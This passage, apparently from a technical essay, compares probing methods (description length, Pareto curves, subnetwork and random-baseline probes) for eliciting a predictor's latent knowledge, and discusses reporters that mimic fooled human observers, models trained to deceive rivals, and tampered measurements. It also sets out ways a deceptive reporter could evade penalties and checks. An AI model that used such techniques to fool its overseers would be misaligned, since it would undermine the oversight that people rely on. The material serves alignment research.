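Researchers still use these codes to compare representations. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses them because ordinary probes' results depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe by the online codelength to get a score comparable across languages. *PolyPythias* (2025) applies description-length probes to fifty language-model training runs and finds that the representations remain similar across random seeds. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos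 Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks to study a time-series model. The paper also erases the property from the activations, because a short code doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Who chooses the code?

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that description length depends on the prior. For a linear probe, one prior makes the probe's share of the description length equal to a penalty on the size of its weight matrix, and another prior would give a different penalty. A researcher can therefore "hack" the prior to favour particular probes, even ones that nobody would consider simple. Stability across ten network sizes doesn't resolve this objection, because Voita and Titov used the same type of prior for all ten.

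An extreme example is a code that represents the human simulator by the single bit 0 and puts a 1 in front of the usual description of every other reporter. This code is valid, and it lengthens the other descriptions by only one bit each.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the general rule that at most 2ᵏ functions can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A code fixed before anyone sees the labels can therefore give short descriptions to only a few functions, and it would usually take some bad luck for an unwanted one to be among them. With reporters, though, this is quite likely, because a developer who lets the reporter reuse the predictor's model of people unintentionally gives the human simulator a short description. The developer would rather give the direct translator a short description, but anyone who could write down the translator to do this would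 already have solved the problem.

The online code doesn't need a prior over weights, but its length depends on the training procedure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that two training algorithms can give different codelengths for the same data and the same starting model. They consider this useful, because some algorithms extract information from data more efficiently than others. A probing researcher can use the same algorithm for every representation and compare the results. For ELK, however, the developer needs to know which of the two reporters the algorithm favors, and fixing the algorithm determines this without revealing it.

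### What a labelling error costs

For a reporter R, the two-part code gives

total cost = C(R) − Σ log₂ p_R(label | predictor's state, question)

where C(R) is the length of the reporter's description. With perfect labels, the two reporters have the same data cost, so C(R) alone decides between them. Labelling errors raise the translator's cost.

Suppose a developer has one million yes-or-no labels, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are wrong because the footage misled the viewer. The human simulator predicts the viewer's answer every time, so its data cost can be close to zero. The direct translator disagrees with the label 1,000 times, and does best by giving its own answers a probability of 99.9%. Each correct label then costs it 0.00144 bits and each wrong one 9.97 bits:

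999,000 × 0.00144 + 1,000 × 9.97 ≈ 11,400 bits

This is about the number of bits needed to list which labels are wrong. The translator has the lower total only if its description is more than 11,400 bits shorter than the simulator's. That is about 700 weights at 16 bits each, which is tiny for a neural network but enough to matter when the two reporters' descriptions are close in length. In the Game of Life example, this requirement would reduce the maximum width at which the translator is preferred from 48 cells to 33.

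Errors that the simulator can't predict add less to the translator's disadvantage. If 500 of the 1,000 errors were slips, such as pressing the wrong button, the simulator's description length would also have to include corrections for those, which would add about 6,200 bits. The translator's disadvantage would fall to 5,200 bits.

A translator with exceptions might do better than either reporter. If all 1,000 errors occurred in scenes with a mirror at a certain angle, a rule that reverses the translator's answer in those scenes might take 600 bits. The developer would then get a reporter that is wrong in those scenes but reports the predictor's beliefs elsewhere. The full 11,400 bits are needed only if the errors have no pattern simple enough for such a rule.

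The operator's labels can add bits to the simulator's total instead. If the operator fools an ordinary viewer in 1% of a million episodes, encoding the errors of a simulator of that viewer takes about 80,800 bits. This would outweigh the 71,000 bits by which the translator is longer than the simulator when the objects in the Game of Life are 100 cells wide. But a simulator of the more thorough viewer would still have a shorter total description than the translator if that viewer's extra knowledge took fewer than 71,000 bits to describe.

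### More labels can favour the wrong reporter

If the error rate stays the same, the cost of errors grows with the number of labels, while the cost of describing the reporter doesn't. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to predict which features a neural network will learn as its training set grows. For N labels, an ideal learner minimises

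description of the model + N × average excess bits per label

With little data, the learner selects a simple shortcut. With more data, better predictions can make up for a longer description, so the learner can select a longer, more accurate rule. With still more, it may select an even longer rule that also exploits peculiarities of the training environments, which may not hold elsewhere. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be both a minimum and a maximum amount of data at which the learner selects a robust rule.

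Suppose there are three candidate reporters. A shortcut that only checks for a diamond-shaped patch takes 5,000 bits to describe and disagrees with 2% of the labels. The direct translator takes 30,000 bits and disagrees with 0.1%. The human simulator takes 80,000 bits and reproduces every label.

| Number of labels | Shortcut (total bits) | Translator (total bits) | Simulator (total bits) | Lowest total |
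|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 19,100 | 31,100 | 80,000 | Shortcut |
| 1 million | 146,400 | 41,400 | 80,000 | Translator |
| 10 million | 1,419,400 | 144,100 | 80,000 | Simulator |

The translator has the shortest total description when there are between about 190,000 and 4.4 million labels. A developer who collected ten million labels of the same quality would wrongly select the simulator, which would look like an improvement because it scores better on held-out labels. If the translator were longer than the simulator, it would not be selected at any number of labels, because the simulator would be both shorter and better at predicting them.

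Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training neural networks to classify images of handwritten digits as low or high. The digit's shape determined the answer, its colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and small watermarks were highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between features in the same order as the ideal compressor. This supports the idea that real training can follow description length, though learning to imitate a human labeller is a very different task from memorising watermarks.

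A reporter also needs enough data because some events are rare. Donoway and colleagues calculate that a rule which saves Δ bits on a fraction π of cases saves about πΔ bits per case overall. If one training episode in 1,000 involves tampering and a rule for recognising it saves 1 bit each time, the rule saves 1,000 bits across a million labels. A learner that minimises description length would leave out the rule if the rule took more than 1,000 bits to describe. The developer can prevent this by adding more episodes of tampering.

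### Widening the margin of error

Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method which favours the translator when the labels are perfect will also tolerate some errors, a tolerance they call the "margin of error". In a two-part code, the margin is the number of bits by which the translator is shorter. A margin of 5,000 bits, for example, would allow for about 390 unpredictable errors in a million labels. It's hard to say how accurate labels must be until someone has a method with a positive margin, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues concentrate on perfect labels.

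They suggest several ways to reduce the harm from errors, including a more forgiving loss. The developer generates an alternative answer and penalises the reporter only if its answer is unambiguously worse, rather than whenever it fails to match a person's answer exactly. The simulator then gains nothing by copying arbitrary choices of wording or judgement. In terms of the code, Alice no longer sends the details that people don't care about. The forgiving loss doesn't help when a person is confident and wrong.

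To reduce confident mistakes, Christiano and colleagues propose an AI critic that points out how a judgement might be wrong, so that the person can decline to label the episode. Suppose the critic leads people to withdraw 200,000 of the million labels, including 900 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The translator would then need about 1,400 bits to encode the remaining 100 errors among 800,000 labels, instead of 11,400. The developer can lose many labels this way, as long as enough confident ones remain. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated AI might be able to make a person uncertain about anything, so the critic itself has to be trustworthy.

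Developers could also re-examine the labels that most influence the reporter. For the translator in the example, a wrong label takes about 7,000 times as many bits to encode as a correct one, so wrong labels should stand out. But if training has already found the human simulator, they won't stand out, because the simulator predicts them as easily as correct ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest using situations in which the two reporters disagree and tracing which training examples push the reporter towards the simulator's answer. The developer could then discard those examples or relabel them much more carefully. This limits extreme caution to the labels where it matters, but it requires some situations where the developer knows how the reporters' answers differ.

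### Learning from few examples

Another way to reduce the number of errors is to use fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues note that if the translator could learn from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would usually leave no errors in the training set. This makes the online code an attractive criterion, because it rewards functions that a training procedure can learn from little data.

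However, the online code cannot rank the two reporters directly, because both predict the same labels on correctly labelled checkable questions. A developer can instead train a fact reporter on the operator's answers and a belief reporter on the viewer's answers, then compare their codelengths. If the viewer's answers took 270 bits and the operator's took 530, as in the worked example, the procedure would need more examples to learn the facts than to learn what the viewer believes. The procedure would then be a poor choice for training a reporter, even if both final accuracies were the same.

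The translator will probably be the slower one to learn in the cases that matter most. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives the standard result that a learner which picks the shortest rule consistent with its data needs a number of examples proportional to k/ε to learn a k-bit rule with an error rate of ε. Doubling the rule's description length therefore doubles the number of examples the guarantee requires. Christiano and colleagues expect honest reporters to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, because the translator is relatively complex in those cases. The guarantee also covers only new questions of the same kind as the training questions, which excludes the uncheckable ones.

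In easier cases, a few examples could be enough to learn the translator. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to show that this can happen when a model already has a capability and training only has to identify which of a small set of rules to use. If the predictor had 1,024 candidate variables and one of them recorded the diamond's location, ten yes-or-no labels could identify it, provided each label eliminated half the remaining candidates. But if another variable recorded what a viewer would believe, no number of correct labels on checkable questions would eliminate it.

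Donoway and colleagues propose a measure for telling whether training brings out a capability that a model already has or teaches it a new one:

excess description length = online codelength − n × test loss

The test loss is the average number of bits the final model needs per label on new examples. Excess description length is meant to count only what generalises. Suppose a model memorises 1,600 random yes-or-no labels. The online code takes about 1,600 bits, and the final model needs almost no bits to reproduce the training labels, so Voita and Titov's subtraction would attribute about 1,600 bits to the model. The model still needs 1 bit for each new random label, so the excess description length is about zero. Hewitt and Liang's random tags would give a positive value, because the same words recur in the test data.

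If a reporter had a low excess description length and answered accurately, that would suggest training mostly brought out something the predictor could already do. That ability could be reporting its own beliefs, but in a language model it could equally be predicting what a person would say.

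## The trade-off curve between accuracy and complexity

Description length adds a probe's complexity and its errors into one total. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues instead plot one against the other, because they think ranking representations by either alone leads to absurd results. A researcher who cares only about accuracy should use the most powerful probe available, but its results then describe the sentences instead of the representation. Ranking by simplicity alone favors a representation that contains only the identity of each word.

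### Pareto-optimal probes and hypervolume

A probe is Pareto-optimal if no competing probe is both more accurate and less complex. Suppose a researcher trains four probes on one representation, with accuracies of 60%, 80%, 75% and 90% at complexities of 10, 40, 50 and 80. The 75% probe isn't Pareto-optimal, because the 80% probe is more accurate and less complex. The other three make up the Pareto frontier.

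Hypervolume summarises the frontier as the area under it. If the researcher caps complexity at 100, the best available accuracy is 60% from 10 to 40, 80% from 40 to 80, and 90% from 80 to 100:

(0.60 × 30 + 0.80 × 40 + 0.90 × 20) / 100 = 0.68

The area could grow indefinitely without a cap on complexity. A second representation that reaches 80% at a complexity of 15 and never improves also has a hypervolume of 0.68, although it is more accurate than the first with simple probes and less accurate with complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend showing the curve alongside the hypervolume.

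### Four measures of complexity

Two of their measures apply to the matrix W of a linear probe. The singular values of W are the factors by which it scales inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

rank(W) = the number of singular values above zero

nuclear norm(W) = the sum of the singular values

A matrix with singular values 5, 3 and 0.01 has a rank of 3 and a nuclear norm of 8.01. One with singular values 50 and 30 has a rank of only 2 but a nuclear norm of 80. Pimentel and colleagues cap the rank by building W from two narrower matrices, and add the nuclear norm to the training loss as a penalty.

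The other two measures, which also work for multilayer probes, are based on how much a probe can memorise. In the label-shuffled measure, the researcher shuffles the labels among all the words in the training set, trains a probe of the same architecture on them and takes its training accuracy as the complexity. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, a word such as "run" can have a different label each time it occurs, and the complexity depends only on how well the probe memorises the training set.

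The fully shuffled version also scrambles the words, so the language model reads nonsense and the probe can't use the regularities of real sentences to help it memorise. For English parsing, this made memorising much harder. Both versions measure the capacity of a probe architecture under given training settings, rather than the particular function the probe learned on the real task.

### Word codes that beat BERT

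A one-hot code represents a word as a list that has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the represented word's position and 0 everywhere else. It identifies the word but contains no information about its context. In an earlier comparison, other researchers found BERT ahead of ELMo at every rank, but they left out the one-hot baseline.

Pimentel and colleagues tested probes in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish on two tasks, labeling parts of speech and naming the grammatical link between two given words, such as subject or object. In all five languages, one-hot codes gave the best accuracy when the probe's nuclear norm had to be very small. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either one-hot codes or fastText vectors beat BERT at every nuclear norm.

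The likely reason is that these tasks mostly depend on a word's identity. A dictionary that gives each word its most common tag, and unknown words the most common tag overall, labels 86% of English words correctly. A similar dictionary for grammatical links is 68% accurate. A very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity, which a one-hot code provides directly.

The one-hot codes also had an advantage that the nuclear norm did not measure. Pimentel and colleagues gave each word its own vector and trained these vectors along with the probe, while all the other representations stayed fixed. The penalty applied only to W. Making the vectors ten times larger and W ten times smaller leaves every prediction unchanged and divides the nuclear norm by ten, so the vectors could hold much of the dictionary without adding to the penalty.

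The label-shuffled results fit this explanation. For Basque parts of speech, one-hot codes have a hypervolume of 0.84 under the nuclear norm, compared with 0.58 for fixed random word vectors. Under label shuffling, where trainable vectors also help a probe memorise, one-hot codes drop to 0.57, compared with 0.63 for the random vectors. The probes were linear for the nuclear norm and mostly multilayer for label shuffling, so the change in complexity measure may not explain the whole reversal.

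Barez and colleagues still advise researchers to prefer simple probes where possible and to compare them with probes trained on random representations. The one-hot result suggests adding a baseline trained only on word identities.

### A harder task

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy and switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's grammatical parent. The table gives hypervolumes under the label-shuffled measure.

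| Language | Parts of speech, BERT | Parts of speech, fastText | Parsing, BERT | Parsing, fastText | Parsing, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText grew from 0.04 to 0.17. Marathi was the exception, with BERT staying slightly behind. On the harder task of parsing, one-hot codes still did best at the simple end of the curve, where Pimentel and colleagues used linear probes with a tight limit on the nuclear norm.

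### Finding a probe inside the model

A curve also depends on the family of probes. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush look for a probe inside BERT instead of adding a network on top. They train a mask that sets some of BERT's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, along with a small classification layer on the output. During training, a penalty favors masks that remove more weights.

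A mask takes one bit for each on-or-off choice. BERT has 72 relevant weight matrices, so a mask that keeps or removes whole matrices takes 72 bits, and one that keeps or removes individual weights takes about 42 million bits. On part-of-speech tagging and parsing, the subnetwork probe was highly accurate at 72 bits, while a multilayer probe became much less accurate when limited to fewer than about 20,000 bits. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every complexity, even when Cao and colleagues counted only one bit for each weight in the multilayer probe.

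They also tested both probes on copies of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should do badly.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT (%) | Only word vectors kept (%) | All weights random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Multilayer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | Multilayer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
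| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | Multilayer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe did better on trained BERT in all three tasks. With random weights, it did clearly worse only on named entities when all of BERT's weights were reset, so the evidence that the probe itself learns less is mixed. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

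The 72-bit figure is low because it leaves out the classification layer and all of BERT's own computation. Someone who received the probe would need the whole model to use it, whereas an ordinary probe needs only the activations. Belinkov raises a similar question about what to count for methods that recover sentence structure from a model's internal scores without training any parameters. The parsing algorithm these methods rely on has its own complexity, so they may not belong at the simple end of the curve.

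A subnetwork of the predictor could likewise be a cheap direct translator or a cheap human simulator, depending on what the predictor already computes.

### A curve for two reporters

Suppose a developer trains reporters with higher and higher limits on description length, and training always returns the reporter that does best on checkable questions. A rough translator might overlook small objects, and a rough simulator might misread details in the footage. The numbers in this example are invented.

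| Limit (thousand bits) | Best translator, checkable questions (%) | Best simulator, checkable questions (%) | Reporter that training returns, checkable questions (%) | The same reporter where observers are fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 20 | 55 | 85 | 85 | 15 |
| 40 | 75 | 93 | 93 | 7 |
| 80 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 or 100 |
| 320 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 or 100 |

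The developer can plot only the fourth column. It rises smoothly from 70% to 100%, with no sign that training switches from a simulator to a translator between 40,000 and 80,000 bits. From 160,000 bits, both reporters fit within the bit limit and are perfectly accurate, so the developer can't tell from the curve which one they have.

The last column adds yes-or-no questions on which observers are known to be fooled, assuming these are as difficult for each reporter as the checkable ones. A simulator answers them correctly only when it fails to copy the observer, so its accuracy on them falls as it gets better at copying. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 bits raises the simulator's accuracy on checkable questions by 23 points and lowers it on the added questions by the same amount.

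Real probes can differ this much. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which a language model sees a secret bit in its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so the labels can't show whether a probe has learned the truth or the prescribed answer. Two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ally questions under different prompts, were both 100% accurate on held-out ally questions.

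On rival questions, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The two probes had the same number of weights, and a curve based on capacity would put them at the same point. The first probe scored 0.920 for the prescribed answer, because the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites on every rival question.

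### What the extra measurement requires

Someone has to know the truth in episodes that fool the observer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) makes this possible with a version of the diamond vault written as short Python programs. A list holds a Diamond object, and code for a protector and a robber then acts on it. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains "Diamond". The robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the remaining two measurements.

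The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. Detection methods could use the measurements but not the diamond's true status, which Roger and colleagues kept for evaluation. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a program with a real diamond above one with a faked diamond.

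The two best probes scored 0.93 and 0.91. Both also used the untrusted programs, for example by learning to recognise cases where the three measurements disagreed. On a second dataset, of stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5 and tended to rate successful deception above real success.

The developer also has to keep the answers out of the reporter's training data. Jayabahu trained probes on both ally and rival questions in a model that had learned to deceive from rewards, and the probes' AUROC on rival questions rose from about 0.006 to 1.000. This shows that the information was still readable, though perhaps only as a copy of the prompt. But once a reporter has been trained on examples of deception, its score on similar examples no longer shows how it would treat deception that nobody can label.

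Labels used to choose between reporters, like labels used to train them, can't also serve as an independent test. If a developer trains 1,000 reporters and keeps the one that scores best on episodes where observers were fooled, that score has become part of the training method. The developer would need fresh episodes, preferably with different tricks, to check the chosen reporter.

### What is written most plainly

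The one-hot result suggests that a strict limit on complexity might select a reporter that relies on the predicted footage. A very simple probe does best with the information its input encodes most explicitly. The predictor has to output the footage, so some of its activations must contain it in a form that is easy to read. A reporter that checks the footage for a bright, diamond-shaped patch on the pedestal could answer most checkable questions, much as a dictionary can tag most English words. In that case, tightening the limit would make the reporter depend more on appearances.

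This doesn't have to happen if the diamond's location is even easier to read than the footage, but a developer who doesn't know how the predictor stores the location can't tell in advance whether it is.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a related problem in language models. They tested methods for finding truth without labels, or with labels only for an easier task. On political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. All the probes they tested were linear, so this is evidence about which feature a method finds when several are available, not about the effect of a stricter limit on probe complexity.

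The trainable word vectors suggest another danger. Christiano and colleagues describe the reporter as a second output attached to the predictor, sharing most of its computation. If training can also change the shared layers, a penalty on the reporter's own weights doesn't count any complexity added to those layers. The developer might measure a tiny reporter while the predictor simulates a person for it. Freezing the predictor, as probing researchers freeze their models, prevents this.

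### Would harder questions reveal more?

Parsing separated BERT from fastText because a probe can't parse a sentence by looking up each word in a dictionary. Parsing is harder for the probe than part-of-speech tagging, but trained annotators can still do it, so the treebank has labels for both tasks.

For the vault, the equivalent is a scene such as the visible theft that leaves a glass copy behind, which fools a patch detector but not a human viewer. In the toy curve, such scenes might lower the simulator's score at 20,000 bits from 85% to 60%. They make the simplest simulators fail, which is useful if the translator is the next simplest option. They can't distinguish the translator from a simulator that judges the scenes as well as people do, and the questions that could distinguish them are too hard for people to label.

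Programs like Roger and colleagues' vault avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the answer by construction, however confusing the measurements are. Even then, we can learn about the reporter from a question only if it is too hard for the observer but still within the predictor's ability. In another of Roger and colleagues' datasets, the task was to tell whether a computer program was correct or merely passed its tests. The models were poor at predicting the test results and poor at judging correctness even when trained on the true answers, and every detection method did badly.

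## Penalties on computation, on late activations and on working with any model

A developer can't tell from a reporter's size how long it runs, which activations it reads or whether it would work with a different predictor. Christiano and colleagues propose penalties based on each of these properties that might favour the direct translator, and add a penalty on answers that look inconsistent across episodes. They find a counterexample to every penalty, but they are less sure of some of these counterexamples than of their counterexample to a penalty on size.

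### Computation time

The simplest version penalises the reporter for the time it spends on each question.

The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the footage, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But looking things up also takes time. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the diamond's presence depends on many of them, even a quick operation on each one adds up. The computation the simulator needs isn't fixed either, because some inferences in a person's model of the world are exponentially hard. Since the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, it might keep an advantage however large the predictor becomes.

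Whether it does depends on the training questions. Suppose the translator needs 10¹¹ operations for any question, while the simulator needs 10⁹ for an easy question and 10¹² for a hard one. The simulator is then faster on average unless at least about 10% of the training questions are hard. Suitable hard questions are difficult to find. An encrypted message would defeat the simulator, but it would probably defeat the predictor too, and then the translator would have nothing to look up. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever set of questions that gives the translator a lasting advantage, and they consider a penalty on computation more hopeful than one on size.

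A mixed reporter, which simulates a person on easy questions and reads the predictor's variables on hard ones, might do better than both. If 20% of the questions were hard, it would average about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, a fifth of what the translator uses. It would also give the wrong answer about a good fake, because a question about footage of a diamond on a pedestal looks easy, so the reporter would answer as a person would.

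Christiano and colleagues would still count the mixed reporter as progress because it contains a translator. They suggest that training might separate the translator from the shortcuts by having people, with AI help, use both to do well on the penalised task, after which the developer would discard the shortcuts. They think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force a typical bad reporter to contain a translator.

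Probing researchers mostly control computation by limiting the number of hidden layers, each of which adds one step, and the limit is the same for every input. A time penalty, by contrast, favors a reporter that stops early on some questions, which also causes problems for the penalty on late activations.

### Reading the predictor's early activations

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last. The human simulator needs that forecast, while the translator needs only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor presumably computes on the way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to charge the reporter for everything it depends on:

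penalty = computation needed to produce the activations it reads + computation it does itself

Without the second term, a reporter could read the raw inputs and redo all of the predictor's computation. A rough way to implement the penalty is to attach a reporter to every layer and favor the earliest one that answers well.

Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. If the predictor computes events in order, the translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because a viewer's belief depends on it.

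The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The picture will show the diamond as safe whatever happens, and the robber will steal it only if nobody can notice.

| Point in the predictor's computation | The diamond | What the viewer will believe |
|---|---|---|
| Robber fixes the camera's picture | Undecided | Safe |
| Robber decides to steal | Will be stolen | Safe |
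| Robber leaves with the diamond | Gone | Safe |
| Predictor completes the footage | Gone | Safe |

A reporter could stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will think so. Here it would stop at the first row and answer "safe". On checkable questions the two facts agree, so stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy, and training favours this reporter if it saves time on any of them. With a very large predictor, even a long search for a reason to stop can save more time than it takes.

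Probing researchers also compare layers, but to find where a property becomes easy to read. They train the same kind of probe on each layer. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, give a reason to be careful with the results. They studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, with two layers above the word vectors. Parts of speech were easier to read from the first layer than the second in almost all their models, including one with random weights, where probe accuracy was 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second. Training can't explain the difference in that model, so it must come from the architecture.

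A property may thus be easy to read from an early layer only because the network has barely changed its input by then. The footage so far and the planned actions enter the predictor at its first layer, so a strong penalty on late activations pushes the reporter towards reading them. Too strong a penalty could also exclude the layers where a translator would work best. The truth probes of Mallen and colleagues often worked best in the middle of the network.

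Several entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest limited how many activations the reporter could read, regardless of where they were in the predictor. If the reporter chooses the activations for each question, this rule also fails in the robber example, since a few activations about the camera are enough to determine what the viewer will believe. Fixing the choice in advance avoids that problem but may leave the translator without the facts it needs. For example, a predictor might list statements about the world in the order it notices them, so nobody could know beforehand where the statement about the diamond will be.

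### Does the reporter need this particular predictor?

Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter according to how many predictors it works with. A translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would be meaningless in a predictor that uses those variables for something else. A human simulator only needs to find the footage and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that stores those in the same place.

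Nobody can count those predictors, so their algorithm searches for the simplest one that would make the reporter's answers look plausible to a person. Leaving out a term for any remaining implausibility, it computes

penalty = size of reporter + (size of real predictor − size of simplest predictor that fits)

The translator's parameters define the reporter and also contain a lot of information about the predictor, so a predictor that fits the translator can't be very simple. But the plausibility test has to be demanding, because if it only checked single answers, the simplest predictor that fits would be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen.

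A bad reporter can avoid the penalty on working with any model by memorising a description of its predictor, so that it works with only that one. Before each question, it checks a random part of the predictor against the description. If they differ, it answers nonsense. Otherwise, it simulates a human. The table compares this reporter with the other two, using invented sizes in millions of bits.

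| Real predictor | Reporter | Size of reporter | Simplest predictor that fits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Direct translator | 8 | 6 | 102 |
| 100 | Human simulator | 5 | 1 | 104 |
| 100 | Simulator with memorised check | 105 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | Direct translator | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Human simulator | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Simulator with memorised check | 7 | 2 | 7 |

With the large predictor, the translator wins although it is bigger than the simulator. Memorising doesn't help, because each memorised bit adds as much to the reporter's size as it removes from the bracket. This is why Christiano and colleagues insist on weighting the two parts equally. If the bracket counted double, the memorising reporter would still score 105, but the translator would score 196. If the developer penalised the reporter's running time instead of its size, memorising would add almost nothing to the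 penalty, because a spot check is quick.

With the small predictor, the translator loses to both. The bracket can save the translator at most 2 million bits, but the translator is 3 million bits larger than the simulator. The Game of Life with very large objects is such a case. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in this penalty when the predictor is far more complex than the reporter, which they consider typical.

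Two contest entries tried to catch the memorising reporter by also penalising reporters that are easy to adapt to many predictors. Scrambling defeats this penalty, because removing the check from a scrambled reporter could be as hard as training a new human simulator. Scrambling also defeats attempts to find a model of a person inside a reporter.

### Random encoders as a baseline

Probing researchers make a similar comparison by repeating an experiment on a network with random weights. If the probe still does well, little of its success comes from what the original network learned. Zhang and Bowman did this for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed labels for how a word can combine with its neighbours. Their trained network was a bidirectional language model that learned from 63 million sentences, and their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives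 accuracy (%) at each network's best layer.

| Task | Share of labels used | Each word's most common tag | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

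With all the labels, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it did worse than a dictionary of common tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying neighbouring words and memorising which combinations go with which tag, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to name a word's neighbours. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained networks' lead on tagging can't come from keeping a better record of the words.

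A developer could run the same baseline for the vault by training a second reporter on an untrained network that receives the same footage and actions. If the second reporter did as well as the first, the first would have had enough capacity to get its answers without the predictor's inferences. Training both reporters on few labels would make the comparison more sensitive. A large gap wouldn't prove that the first reporter is a translator, because a human simulator would also do better with a trained predictor if it could reuse the predictor's computations for recognising objects or modelling people.

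The baseline also differs from the specificity penalty in that researchers train a new probe for the random network, whereas the penalty involves keeping one reporter fixed and searching for other predictors it works with. A trained linear probe would fail on almost any other network, even one that encodes the same property equally well, because that network would encode the property along a different direction.

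### Suspicious patterns across episodes

A human simulator treats each episode separately and gives the answer that a viewer would find convincing. Its answers across many episodes may form strange patterns. For example, if two episodes differ only in whether a viewer could see the tampering, it might report tampering only in the one where it is visible. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing patterns that a person would find implausible.

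In one worked example, a robber is trying to steal the diamond. Over all the plans, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans have a feature X, such as repeated memory accesses that help to corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49%, while people, who see no significance in X, keep their estimate at 1%. The diamond therefore appears safe in about 50% of the predictor's forecasts with X, whereas people would expect 2%.

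The translator outputs the predictor's own probabilities, which are 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond. If the two are independent, both are true in 0.49% of cases.

The simulator starts from the forecast footage, in which the diamond appears safe half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, at about 50% each. The simulator thus reports each of them in about 25% of cases. It seldom reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage:

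P(both | appears safe) = (0.01 × 0.01) / 0.0199 ≈ 0.5%

P(both) ≈ 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.25%

Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's last figure as 0.5%, which seems to be the probability given that the diamond appears safe. Correcting this makes the pattern slightly stronger.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
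| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |

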